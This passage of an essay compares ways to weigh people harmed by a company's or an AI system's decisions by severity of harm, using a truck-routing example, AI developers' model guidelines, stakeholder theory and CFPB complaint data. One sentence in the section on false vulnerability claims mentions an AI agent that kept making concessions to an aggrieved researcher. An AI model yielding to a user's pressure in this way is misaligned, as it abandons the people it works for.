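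*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a Turing Institute workbook aimed mainly at civil servants, redefines salience. It treats stakeholders as salient to the degree that they can influence a project, have urgent claims on it, or have legitimate interests, rights or vulnerabilities that it could affect. The renters qualify because the trucks could harm them. But any one condition is enough, so a party with influence and nothing at stake also qualifies.

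In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method that grew out of the 2021 proposal. The *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility, and cites the UN Guiding Principles among its sources for the definition. Teams assess severity together with probability.

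The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines this method with lists of risk factors and areas of concern. Teams identify people who may affect a system or be affected by it, and consider characteristics that could make them vulnerable. They also consider vulnerability when assessing scope. HUDERIA is not binding, and countries that have joined the Council's AI treaty may use all or part of it, or another method that meets the treaty's requirements.

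A ranking by severity would put a suburban resident with severe asthma ahead of a healthy young renter who suffers little from the same fumes, even if the renter has less power.

### Adding harm to the salience model

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) keeps power, legitimacy and urgency as attributes for identifying stakeholders and adds harm, which it takes from a 2022 article by Gloria Miller. Harm is how badly a project could affect a party's interests. Following Miller, the paper treats a party with at least two of these attributes as an important stakeholder. For example, prisoners awaiting trial are important stakeholders in software that predicts reoffending, because it could harm them directly and their claim is urgent.

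This helps people who have a legitimate claim but don't know about the danger. They would have only one attribute in the 1997 model, but the harm gives them a second. The second attribute may still not improve their place in a ranking. In the earlier example of a program that gave streets one point per attribute, the street with noise ranked above both streets with crashes. Noise and crashes are both harms, so every street would gain a point and the order would stay the same. To change the order, the program would have to measure how severe each harm was and stop giving points for power.

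Jauhar and colleagues come closer to this in discussing when each party should take part in a project. Urgency should normally count first, expertise second and power last. If a powerful party has urgent information, developers should listen because the information is urgent. They think this order is very unlikely to hold in practice, since powerful parties have more control over the process. They also admit that their judgments about who has which attribute are subjective.

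### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers can also include severity in the guidance they use to train models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists factors to weigh when a request could lead to harm, including how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how directly Claude would be responsible. Severity, the number of people affected and reversibility closely match the UN's scale, scope and remediability, and none of these factors depends on whether the victims could retaliate.

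OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, relies more on rules. The 2025 versions include preventing serious harm to users or others among their general goals, and they set specific rules on matters such as dangerous information and privacy. The models otherwise follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules override instructions from the business that builds on the model, and those override the user's. Third parties give no instructions, so their protection depends largely on OpenAI's rules.

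Both companies also want their models to be useful to their principals, which can conflict with protecting other people. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude can object to a harmful task or refuse it. But Anthropic wants strict limits on Claude intervening against harms nobody asked it to address, and for now largely rules out Claude reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. OpenAI similarly doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality.

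These limits make sense for systems that can misread a situation or be deceived by forged evidence. They also mean a Claude-based routing agent could refuse to send trucks down route B but should not write to warn the renters. If the company then switched to other software, the renters would still not know what was happening.

Under both documents, people's ability to retaliate can also matter indirectly. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behavior could cause the company, although Anthropic's interests should otherwise get no special weight. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. People who can sue or attract publicity are the most likely to cause such harm, so a model that gave this harm much weight would treat them more carefully than others.

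A developer could limit this effect by having the model first compare how much each option would harm third parties, and consider the company's liability only when two options are about equally harmful. People who can't sue would still be at a disadvantage in those cases.

### Prompting models to name affected people

A ranking by severity can include only the people someone has thought of. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested a prompt that makes a language model look for affected people. The model first describes the person making the decision, then lists the stakeholders and what each has at stake. It follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead for each stakeholder and states what remains uncertain before it chooses.

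Cooper and Velásquez gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI 100 everyday moral dilemmas. When they told the models only to think step by step, 15 to 31 percent of the answers named at most one party with a stake in the outcome. With the new prompt, the figure was about 1 percent or less for every model. The share of answers that expressed no uncertainty also fell, from 50–72 percent to 1–24 percent.

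In one dilemma, a project manager had to decide what to do after an important team member fell seriously ill. The model's ordinary answer mentioned only the team member, but with the new prompt it considered six parties, including the rest of the team, who might burn out, and the customers waiting for the work.

Answers to the new prompt were five to seven times as long, which gave the models more room to mention people. After Cooper and Velásquez adjusted for length, the OpenAI and xAI models still named more parties, but the two Claude models did not. On three of the four models, the new prompt also did better than one that asked for long step-by-step reasoning. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase in the number of parties came from the instruction to list them. A developer who wants a model to consider outsiders should therefore ask for them explicitly, not only ask the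 model to think longer.

Naming the people affected is only the first step in ranking them by severity of harm. The measure counted an executive whose credibility was at stake the same as the sick employee, and it did not show whether either changed the decision. Two of the four language models tested also did the counting. On a test of social sycophancy, the new prompt made models less likely to simply validate users or accept their framing of a problem, which could help the people in those disputes who are absent from the conversation.

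Cooper and Velásquez also had models debate dilemmas in three roles: the person making the decision, the person it affected most and a third party. A moderator then wrote a proposal that addressed their objections. On one set of scenarios, all three accepted it 95 percent of the time. The few rejections came mainly from roles whose interests the proposal seriously damaged, and Cooper and Velásquez suggest passing such cases to a human. Such rejections would be a useful warning, but a model playing a renter may accept terms that real renters would refuse.

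### What information about power is still good for

A company that ranks harms by severity still needs to know who has power, partly to predict what others will do. If the suburb could get a court to close route A to trucks within a month, a plan that relied on route A would fail. The company should know this before it signs delivery contracts. It might then look for a third road, or agree with the residents on quieter hours.

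The cost of a lawsuit doesn't make the suburb's injuries worse. If the company expects to compensate the suburb for 60 of its 100 units of harm, the payment moves that part of the loss from the residents to the company, and the total stays at 100. On route B, the company would expect to compensate the renters for 15 units and leave them with 285, for a total of 300. Route A is still less harmful when everyone's losses count, unless legal fees are enormous. If drivers would lose their jobs because of a lawsuit, the company should count that as harm to the drivers.

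Information about power also helps a company find people who need protection. If it knows which residents seldom complain, like those in the slower-reporting neighborhoods of New York and Chicago, it can send someone to check whether they have been harmed. A company following the expected-cost rule would use the same information to identify the people it could harm at the least cost to itself.

The best response to a harm may also depend on the victims' power. A compensation fund that pays anyone who submits medical records and a claim form might work in the suburb, where people have doctors and lawyers. Some renters would never apply, so the company would do better to move the trucks or pay every household without requiring a claim. Powerful parties can also help. For example, a city could ban trucks from both roads.

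To check whether it is using power only in these ways, a company could rerun its assessment after swapping which district can sue. The swap should change its forecast of lawsuits and perhaps its choice of remedy, but not its estimate of how badly the trucks hurt each district.

### Limited attention

Managers attend to powerful people partly because they can't attend to everyone, and a severity ranking doesn't give them more time. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, acknowledge that listing everyone a model affects indirectly can seem intractable. Even a tool that helps doctors write clinical notes affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. Ziems and colleagues know of no formula for choosing among such people, but they suggest considering who may be poorly represented in design decisions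 and who is most likely to be harmed, immediately and over time.

Companies can't address every harm at once, which is why the UN procedure has them rank harms. But limited attention also gives companies a reason to rely on complaints, because complainants have already found the harm. Looking for unreported harm costs money, and much of the search may turn up nothing.

A company can limit that cost by searching more thoroughly where the possible harm is greater. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* includes a triage step meant to keep the method from being too burdensome for low-risk systems. A team that can inspect ten streets a month might choose the eight with the worst known dangers and pick the other two at random from districts that seldom report anything. The random visits would find fewer problems at first, but they would show how much the complaint records miss.

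Addressing the worst harms first could also mean that lesser ones are never addressed. If new collisions kept happening, the company might never deal with the noise. Since the UN Principles cover all harms to human rights, a company should set aside some time for smaller ones, particularly those it can fix cheaply. For example, it shouldn't wait for a new road to be built before setting a speed limit that costs almost nothing.

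### Harms that are hard to compare or verify

A company may have to choose between preventing one permanent injury and preventing a hundred families from losing a month's income. The injury is graver and harder to undo, but the lost income affects more people. The UN Principles provide no way to weigh one against the other. The Turing Institute's scoring method does so by assigning points to each, but the point values are a choice, and different values could reverse the ranking.

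This is a serious problem if software must produce a single precise ranking, but many decisions don't need one. If route B exposes more people to graver injuries that are harder to undo, it is worse no matter how a developer weighs the three criteria. When the criteria point in different directions, the developer can program the system to pass the case to a person, who should record the reasons for the choice.

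Verifying harm creates a worse problem, because the suburb's residents can afford better evidence of their harm than the renters can. If the system scores undocumented harm as zero, it will again favor the suburb, even though its developer removed every reference to lawsuits.

The system should instead treat missing evidence as uncertainty. Suppose the suburb's harm is between 90 and 110 units, but the renters' could be from 50 to 550. The renters' harm might be smaller, but it might also be five times as great, so the company has good reason to test the air on route B before it chooses. The company should pay for the tests, not the renters. Leslie and colleagues also want affected people to help judge severity, since the same event can harm different groups differently and outsiders may not know how.

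### False claims of vulnerability

If vulnerable people get more attention, other people have a reason to pretend to be vulnerable. A caller could invent a sick child to move up a repair queue, and a company could claim that a safety rule will bankrupt it. Language models may be especially easy to deceive because they often can't check what people tell them. Distress can influence a model even when the grievance is real, as it did with the agent that kept making concessions to an aggrieved researcher.

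A company can establish many of the facts that determine severity without asking residents how poor or frightened they are. For example, it can count trucks, measure fumes and look up accident records. Powerful people can exaggerate too, and consultants may help them do it more convincingly. Ignoring claims of vulnerability would therefore not prevent exaggeration, and would mostly hurt people who have no other way to make themselves heard.

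When the facts are hard to check, the evidence a system requires should depend on what the person asks for. Suppose someone says that trucks on a street are making her child ill. Stopping the trucks for a week would prevent 100 units of harm if she is telling the truth, and would cause the company 10 units of harm either way. Stopping them is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the claim is true.

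Now suppose she asks for the private medical records of everyone on the street to prove her case. If her claim is true, disclosing them would again prevent 100 units of harm, and we assume for simplicity that it would not harm the neighbors. If her claim is false, disclosure would do the neighbors 200 units of harm. The system should then refuse unless there is more than a two-in-three chance that she is telling the truth. It could still stop the trucks while someone tests the air.

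## Who judges legitimacy and who speaks for people without power

The company in that example should stop the trucks if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the mother is telling the truth. Managers who think of the renters as people who complain about everything may put the chance at 5 percent and keep the trucks running. A doctor who had examined the neighbors' children might put it at 30 percent, in which case the company should stop the trucks. Although the rule doesn't take power into account, managers still determine the outcome if they choose whose estimate to use.

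Several critics of stakeholder theory argue more broadly that removing power from the ranking criteria isn't enough if powerful people still decide whose claims are legitimate and whose harm is recorded.

### Critics of ranking stakeholders

In 2012, Derry argued that organizational theorists should stop trying to establish who "really counts", a phrase from the full title of the 1997 article on salience. Derry objected to a theory that takes the manager's point of view and lets managers define which stakeholders are legitimate. Employees in badly protected workplaces have few rights to appeal to, so a manager can easily regard their demands as improper. Derry also held researchers responsible for the effects of the models they teach.

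In *An ethical systemic stakeholder management approach with reference to marginalized poverty*, Vignini and Rusconi explain that Derry connected this neglect with what Freeman called the separation thesis, the idea that a business decision has no moral content and a moral decision has no business content. A manager who accepts it can treat the choice between two truck routes as pure logistics and leave the renters' health to public authorities or charities.

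*Regarding Marginal Stakeholders* (Gibson, 2017) focuses on people whom a company affects but who cannot influence its goals, now or in the foreseeable future. Some stakeholder theorists do not count them as legitimate stakeholders. Others assume that influential advocates or appeals to human rights will protect them. Gibson replies that companies sometimes benefit while harming identifiable people who have neither protection, in places where nobody respects rights and the law offers no significant recourse.

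Managers may also fail to notice some people at all. Van Buren and Schrempf-Stirling argue in *Making the invisible visible* (2023) that stakeholders become invisible when they are both powerless and marginal. They explain this partly by proximity, one element of a theory about how strongly people feel a decision's moral importance. A dispatcher who lives in the suburb hears the trucks on route A at night but may know route B only as a line on a screen. She could want to treat everyone fairly and still not think about the renters.

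In *Marginalized Stakeholder Theory*, Chowdhury (2026) extends the criticism to scholars. He argues that management research overlooks or takes over work on marginalized people, so the people who suffer a harm have little say in how experts describe it. He links this to colonial history and to the power Western institutions still have over what counts as knowledge. He says companies should get marginalized people's direct consent before adopting policies that affect them, give them full information, let them choose who represents them, and accept that some may not want to talk to the company at all.

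### Whether a company can do without a criterion

The strongest reply to these critics is that claims conflict, so a company that refuses to rank them will still favor someone. The trucks have to take some road, and if nobody states a rule for choosing it, the dispatcher will fall back on habit or on whoever called most recently, which is unlikely to help the renters. The renters can at least dispute a published rule.

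Derry's proposal is mainly about what scholars should study, and it doesn't determine which road the dispatcher should take. Gibson concludes that a company must consider its duties to everyone it affects, including the powerless. The company must then consider the renters, but it must also consider the suburb, and considering both doesn't settle which to protect when it can protect only one.

Van Buren and Schrempf-Stirling offer three principles: an ethical commitment to making stakeholders less invisible, an analysis of the business to find what marginalized people contribute to it, and taking rights seriously. The analysis would help an unnoticed worker in a supplier's factory more than the renters, who contribute nothing to the haulage company. Taking rights seriously would help the renters, but the suburb's residents also have rights, so the company would still need a way to compare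 rights violations.

Vignini and Rusconi reply to the critics by defending what they see as the original form of stakeholder management, in which ethics and business are inseparable. They describe ethics and business as always converging but never fully meeting, so managers must keep correcting decisions that neglect poor people. This answers the charge that stakeholder theory has to be instrumental. It does less to answer Derry, because managers would still make the corrections.

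Chowdhury's requirement of consent comes closest to a usable rule. If the renters refuse, the company may not send trucks down their road. He accepts that a company may therefore lose much of its profit or have to abandon a project. But suppose poor families live on both routes and both groups refuse. The company could pay for the road with no houses. If there were no such road, it would have to stop deliveries, and its drivers, who might lose their jobs, could reasonably say that nobody had asked for their consent.

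Chowdhury also relies on judgments of legitimacy. He writes that scholars can't take every claim of marginalization at face value, and gives the example of Australia's Climate Study Group, seven men with links to mining and conservative think tanks who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. He is right that they shouldn't get special consideration for having their views dismissed. But he places them outside "established scientific and progressive frameworks", and somebody has to decide what those frameworks include. It is much harder to judge whether a group is progressive enough than to check a claim about the climate against evidence. A political test could also exclude people who are harmed, such as a renter with objectionable politics who gets asthma from the trucks.

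The reply is therefore a good argument against giving up criteria, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. A company can adopt severity of harm as its criterion and still choose the doctor, the air monitors and the definition of an illness. The company could separate these jobs by publishing its estimate for each road, paying for a tester whom the residents choose, and letting someone outside the company settle disputes about the results. This wouldn't give the renters a veto, but managers could no longer dismiss their illnesses simply by declining to record them.

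### How patients in South Africa got cheaper drugs

Powerless people can try to gain power instead of waiting for a company to consider them fairly. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group of people with HIV/AIDS and other local activists, campaigned against 39 multinational drug companies over the price of patented HIV drugs. According to Chowdhury, who draws on earlier accounts of the campaign, the companies did not engage with the group or change their prices until they faced a substantial loss of profit.

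Allies were important to TAC. President Thabo Mbeki and his supporters did not help it directly, but an opposing faction of the ANC helped it indirectly. (The ANC, which had been an example of a movement without power in the salience model, was by then in government.) TAC later won backing from government agencies in the United States and the European Union, which left the companies isolated. They settled out of court and offered different prices for developing countries, including South Africa.

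The patients needed the drugs just as badly before they had allies. If the companies had given proper weight to that need, they would have reconsidered their prices without a threat. Anyone who died for lack of treatment while the campaign gathered support gained nothing from its success. Considering people's needs can therefore help them sooner than gaining power would, and it doesn't require sick people to spend time organizing.

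Consideration also depends on the company's continued goodwill, whereas people who have forced a concession may be able to defend it. Chowdhury doubts that they always can, because marginalized groups often gain influence only temporarily and their members don't benefit from it equally. But the new prices also applied to other developing countries, so they could help patients who had never campaigned.

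Third parties seem to have been essential to TAC's success, which is in some tension with Chowdhury's advice that companies should rely less on them when dealing with marginalized people. He could answer that TAC needed third parties only because the companies had refused to deal with it fairly from the start. He also warns that a company facing an alliance tends to negotiate with its strongest member, which can leave the marginalized group dissatisfied with the result. TAC's campaign succeeded, and scholars have less reason to write about groups that fell apart before any company noticed them.

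### Choosing a representative

Most powerless people depend on others to press their claims, as dependent stakeholders do in the salience model. These representatives differ in who chooses them and in what they can force a company to do.

| Representative | Who chooses it | What it can compel | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, such as a regulator | A government or court | Fines and orders within its jurisdiction | It may want the project to go ahead, or never hear of the harm |
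| Advocacy group | Its staff, members and donors | Nothing directly, so it relies on publicity, votes and lawsuits | It may put its donors' priorities first |
| Lawyers in a class action | The people who sue, with a judge's approval | A binding judgment or settlement | The claims may be too different, or the cause too hard to prove |
| Participants in AI design | Usually the developer | Usually nothing | The developer may ignore them or never invite the people at risk |
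| Organization of the people affected | Its members | Whatever its protests and allies can force | Members may be too ill, poor or scattered to keep it going |

A guardian can issue orders, but powerless people seldom choose their guardian, and it may side against them. In the Indian state of West Bengal, the government agreed to acquire 1,000 acres of farmland at Singur for a Tata car plant. Farmers who opposed the plant turned to an opposition party, the Trinamool Congress, and Tata eventually moved the plant to another part of India. Chowdhury points out that parties may support marginalized groups to win elections. In 2011, Trinamool defeated a party that had ruled the state for 34 years. The party and the farmers shared a goal for long enough to help the farmers, but a group whose votes made no difference would have had less to offer a party.

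Advocacy groups have a similar problem with donors. Chowdhury argues that many NGOs depend on influential donors in rich countries, and may represent marginalized people in ways that help the NGO survive. His most serious example is an open-pit coal mine that Asia Energy proposed at Phulbari in Bangladesh. The company hired several NGOs to renegotiate with villagers. After police killed three people at a protest, the NGOs tried to hide the damage the mine would do and proposed land payments that Chowdhury calls suspicious overcompensation. More than a decade later, the company had not opened the mine.

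NGOs paid by a mining company are weak evidence of how independent NGOs behave. Greenpeace, for example, had no such conflict of interest when it helped reveal the mercury dumping at Kodaikanal. The Asia Energy case still shows why it matters who can dismiss a representative, because the company could stop paying the NGOs but the villagers could not fire them.

Courts reduce this problem in class actions, because a judge has to approve the class's representatives. Courts can also force a company to comply, which no NGO can do. But a court usually acts after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it. An organization run by the affected people can act earlier and is accountable to its members, though the renters would have to build one before the trucks arrived, probably while working long hours.

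### Taking part in the design of AI systems

Developers can ask people what they think of an AI system before it harms anyone, an approach called participatory AI that has improved some systems. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, cite a study in which parents helped to examine software that predicts risks to children's welfare and gave researchers a fuller understanding of how it might fail. The parents had an obvious connection with the software, and Ajmani and colleagues wanted to know what happens to people whose connection is less direct.

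The study draws on interviews with 12 people, three each from among researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Its test of participation has three conditions, each of which depends on the one before: people must have enough information to decide whether to take part, be free to refuse, and be able to influence the result. The sequence adapts Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which ranked public consultations by how much power they gave citizens.

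The data workers often lacked all three. Before Fiona (the names are pseudonyms) took a job moderating online content, the company showed her samples and warned that the work might be slightly challenging. It then had her watch gruesome videos from the war in her home country, and she did not realize that her work was training an AI system. Katie, who labeled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said most workers skip long consent forms because reading them is unpaid. She became an activist after she had to tag photographs of border crossings for a task.

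Information alone didn't help much. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator and researcher, knew that companies trained language models on content from her platform, but she could only let them use her work or leave a community that mattered to her. By contrast, Falen, a clinician who labeled mental health data, had an employer who let her decline a session she found too distressing and ask for another without much downside, and she was glad to take part.

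Some developers tried hard to involve people. Sean, who built software for farmers, consulted them about their needs and revised his model after they used it. He could do this because he knew who the farmers were and could visit them. Maddie, who trained models on public datasets, could not ask every author for permission, so she wrote articles to inform the public instead. She had no way to know whether the articles reached the people whose data she used, and she said the effort could feel hollow.

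Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a project look fair without giving anyone influence over it. Ajmani and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that some researchers tried to correct participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. A haulage company could invite ten renters to a workshop and still send its trucks past their homes as planned. If it then described the route as the product of community consultation, the renters' later complaints might seem less legitimate.

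Twelve interviews can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers also recruited through professional Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they reached people who already had some connection with AI. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract. The renters have no such influence and would not fit this definition, so the study probably understates how hard it is to involve people like them. The obstacle Maddie met would be even greater for a developer who did not know which streets the software would eventually affect.

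Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many of the improvements their interviewees wanted depend on technology companies or regulation. Without either, developers can involve people in small ways but can't give them much control. A law could, for example, require a company to answer participants' objections in writing and let a regulator delay a system until it did, though the company might still choose the participants.

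### Whether AI makes complaining easier

Language models can help a person write a formal complaint in minutes, which might make it easier for powerless people to represent themselves. The best evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus and records their responses.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints came from language models. The estimate rose from 1.5 percent before ChatGPT, which represents false positives, to 17.7 percent by August 2024. By the end of the period, it was 18.2 percent in highly urban areas and 10.9 percent elsewhere. It was slightly higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9 percent) than in areas with more (17.4 percent). This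 is encouraging because new technology usually spreads first among educated people, but the figures describe areas, and the people who complain in a less educated area may be its more educated residents.

Using a language model seems to help people with complaints get relief from companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. People who use a language model may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether people use a language model but should not otherwise affect how companies respond. They estimated that using one raised the probability of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). People who would otherwise have had worse outcomes were more likely to use one.

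Better style alone may not explain the gain. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite CFPB complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status, without changing the facts. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. They were slightly more generous to older, college-educated and higher-status styles, but on held-out complaints in the final test, no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style.

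Priest tested AI systems, but human staff may have handled most of the complaints that Shin and colleagues studied, and polish may influence people more. A language model may also prompt users to include facts they would have left out, or to ask for a specific remedy. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* describes an analysis of nearly two million complaints, which found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to request refunds explicitly, claim fraud and send supporting evidence. A chatbot can easily suggest asking for a refund, but customers who never kept a receipt would still lack that evidence.

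A company that used AI to decide complaints could also remove differences in writing style first. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style, GPT-4o-mini's gap by education shrank by 94 percent and its gap by social status by 87 percent. The same rewriting reversed two of another system's gaps, so a company would have to test it on its own software.

A gain of 6.9 points would matter a great deal to many complainants, but it might not change the result of the expected-cost rule. Suppose writing help raised the renters' chance of making the haulage company pay from 5 to 11.9 percent and did nothing for the suburb. The expected cost of route B would rise from 15 to 35.7, still well below route A's 60. If the suburb's residents gained as much as the renters, the gap would be wider.

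### Organized complainants and the response to them

Organizations can use language models too. Liang and colleagues estimated that language models generated up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases, a larger share than in consumer complaints. A business that files complaints for thousands of clients can save an afternoon's work on each one, far more in total than a person with one grievance saves.

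This appears to be happening on a large scale. The CFPB (2026) counted about 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. About 88 percent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The agency attributes the growth partly to credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed from their credit reports. According to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, the agency claims that these firms use mass-produced AI disputes to get companies to delete legitimate debts.

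Some of these complaints evidently succeed. According to the CFPB, the three national credit bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. This number rose about 60 percent, while complaints of all kinds roughly doubled. The figures don't separate credit repair firms' complaints from those of people acting alone, so they don't show which group gained more. They also count deletions of accurate debts together with corrections of mistakes.

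The agency's account of the abuse calls for some caution. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that consumer advocates and former employees think the agency is discouraging complaints, and that its latest staffing plan would cut the team that handles them by 40 percent from its early 2025 size. An agency that wants fewer complaints has a reason to describe many of them as fake. But the credit bureaus also report fake complaints, and consumers' own grievances alone can't easily explain a rise from 1.7 to 6.6 million complaints in two years.

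Whatever the cause, the average complaint may now achieve less. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reports that complaints from Alabama rose by 106 percent between two seven-month periods a year apart, while the rate of relief fell from 49 to 35 percent. The group blames the agency's new leadership, although an increase in weak complaints would also lower the rate. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found that the share of checking and savings complaints ending in a payment fell at most large institutions from 2018 to 2026, a decline that began well before ChatGPT was released.

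The CFPB has responded by requiring complainants to use two-factor authentication, prove their identity and address, and first try to resolve the dispute through the standard process. Identity checks could slow firms that file in bulk, and honest complainants would benefit if staff had fewer duplicates to read. But people without a stable address or a reliable phone may fail the same checks. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, one expert warns of the effect on vulnerable people who already have trouble getting help. Organized firms can learn the new procedure once and use it for every client, while most individuals will go through it for the first time.

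Some people would not complain under either procedure. In the Information Sciences Institute's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice*, researcher Mayank Kejriwal observes that a homeless person who has been defrauded isn't going to write to the CFPB. An AI assistant with access to a customer's bank statements could help her more than a writing tool if she doesn't know she has lost money, because it could notice a wrongful charge. It could warn a renter about the trucks only if someone had measured the air quality on her street and published the results.
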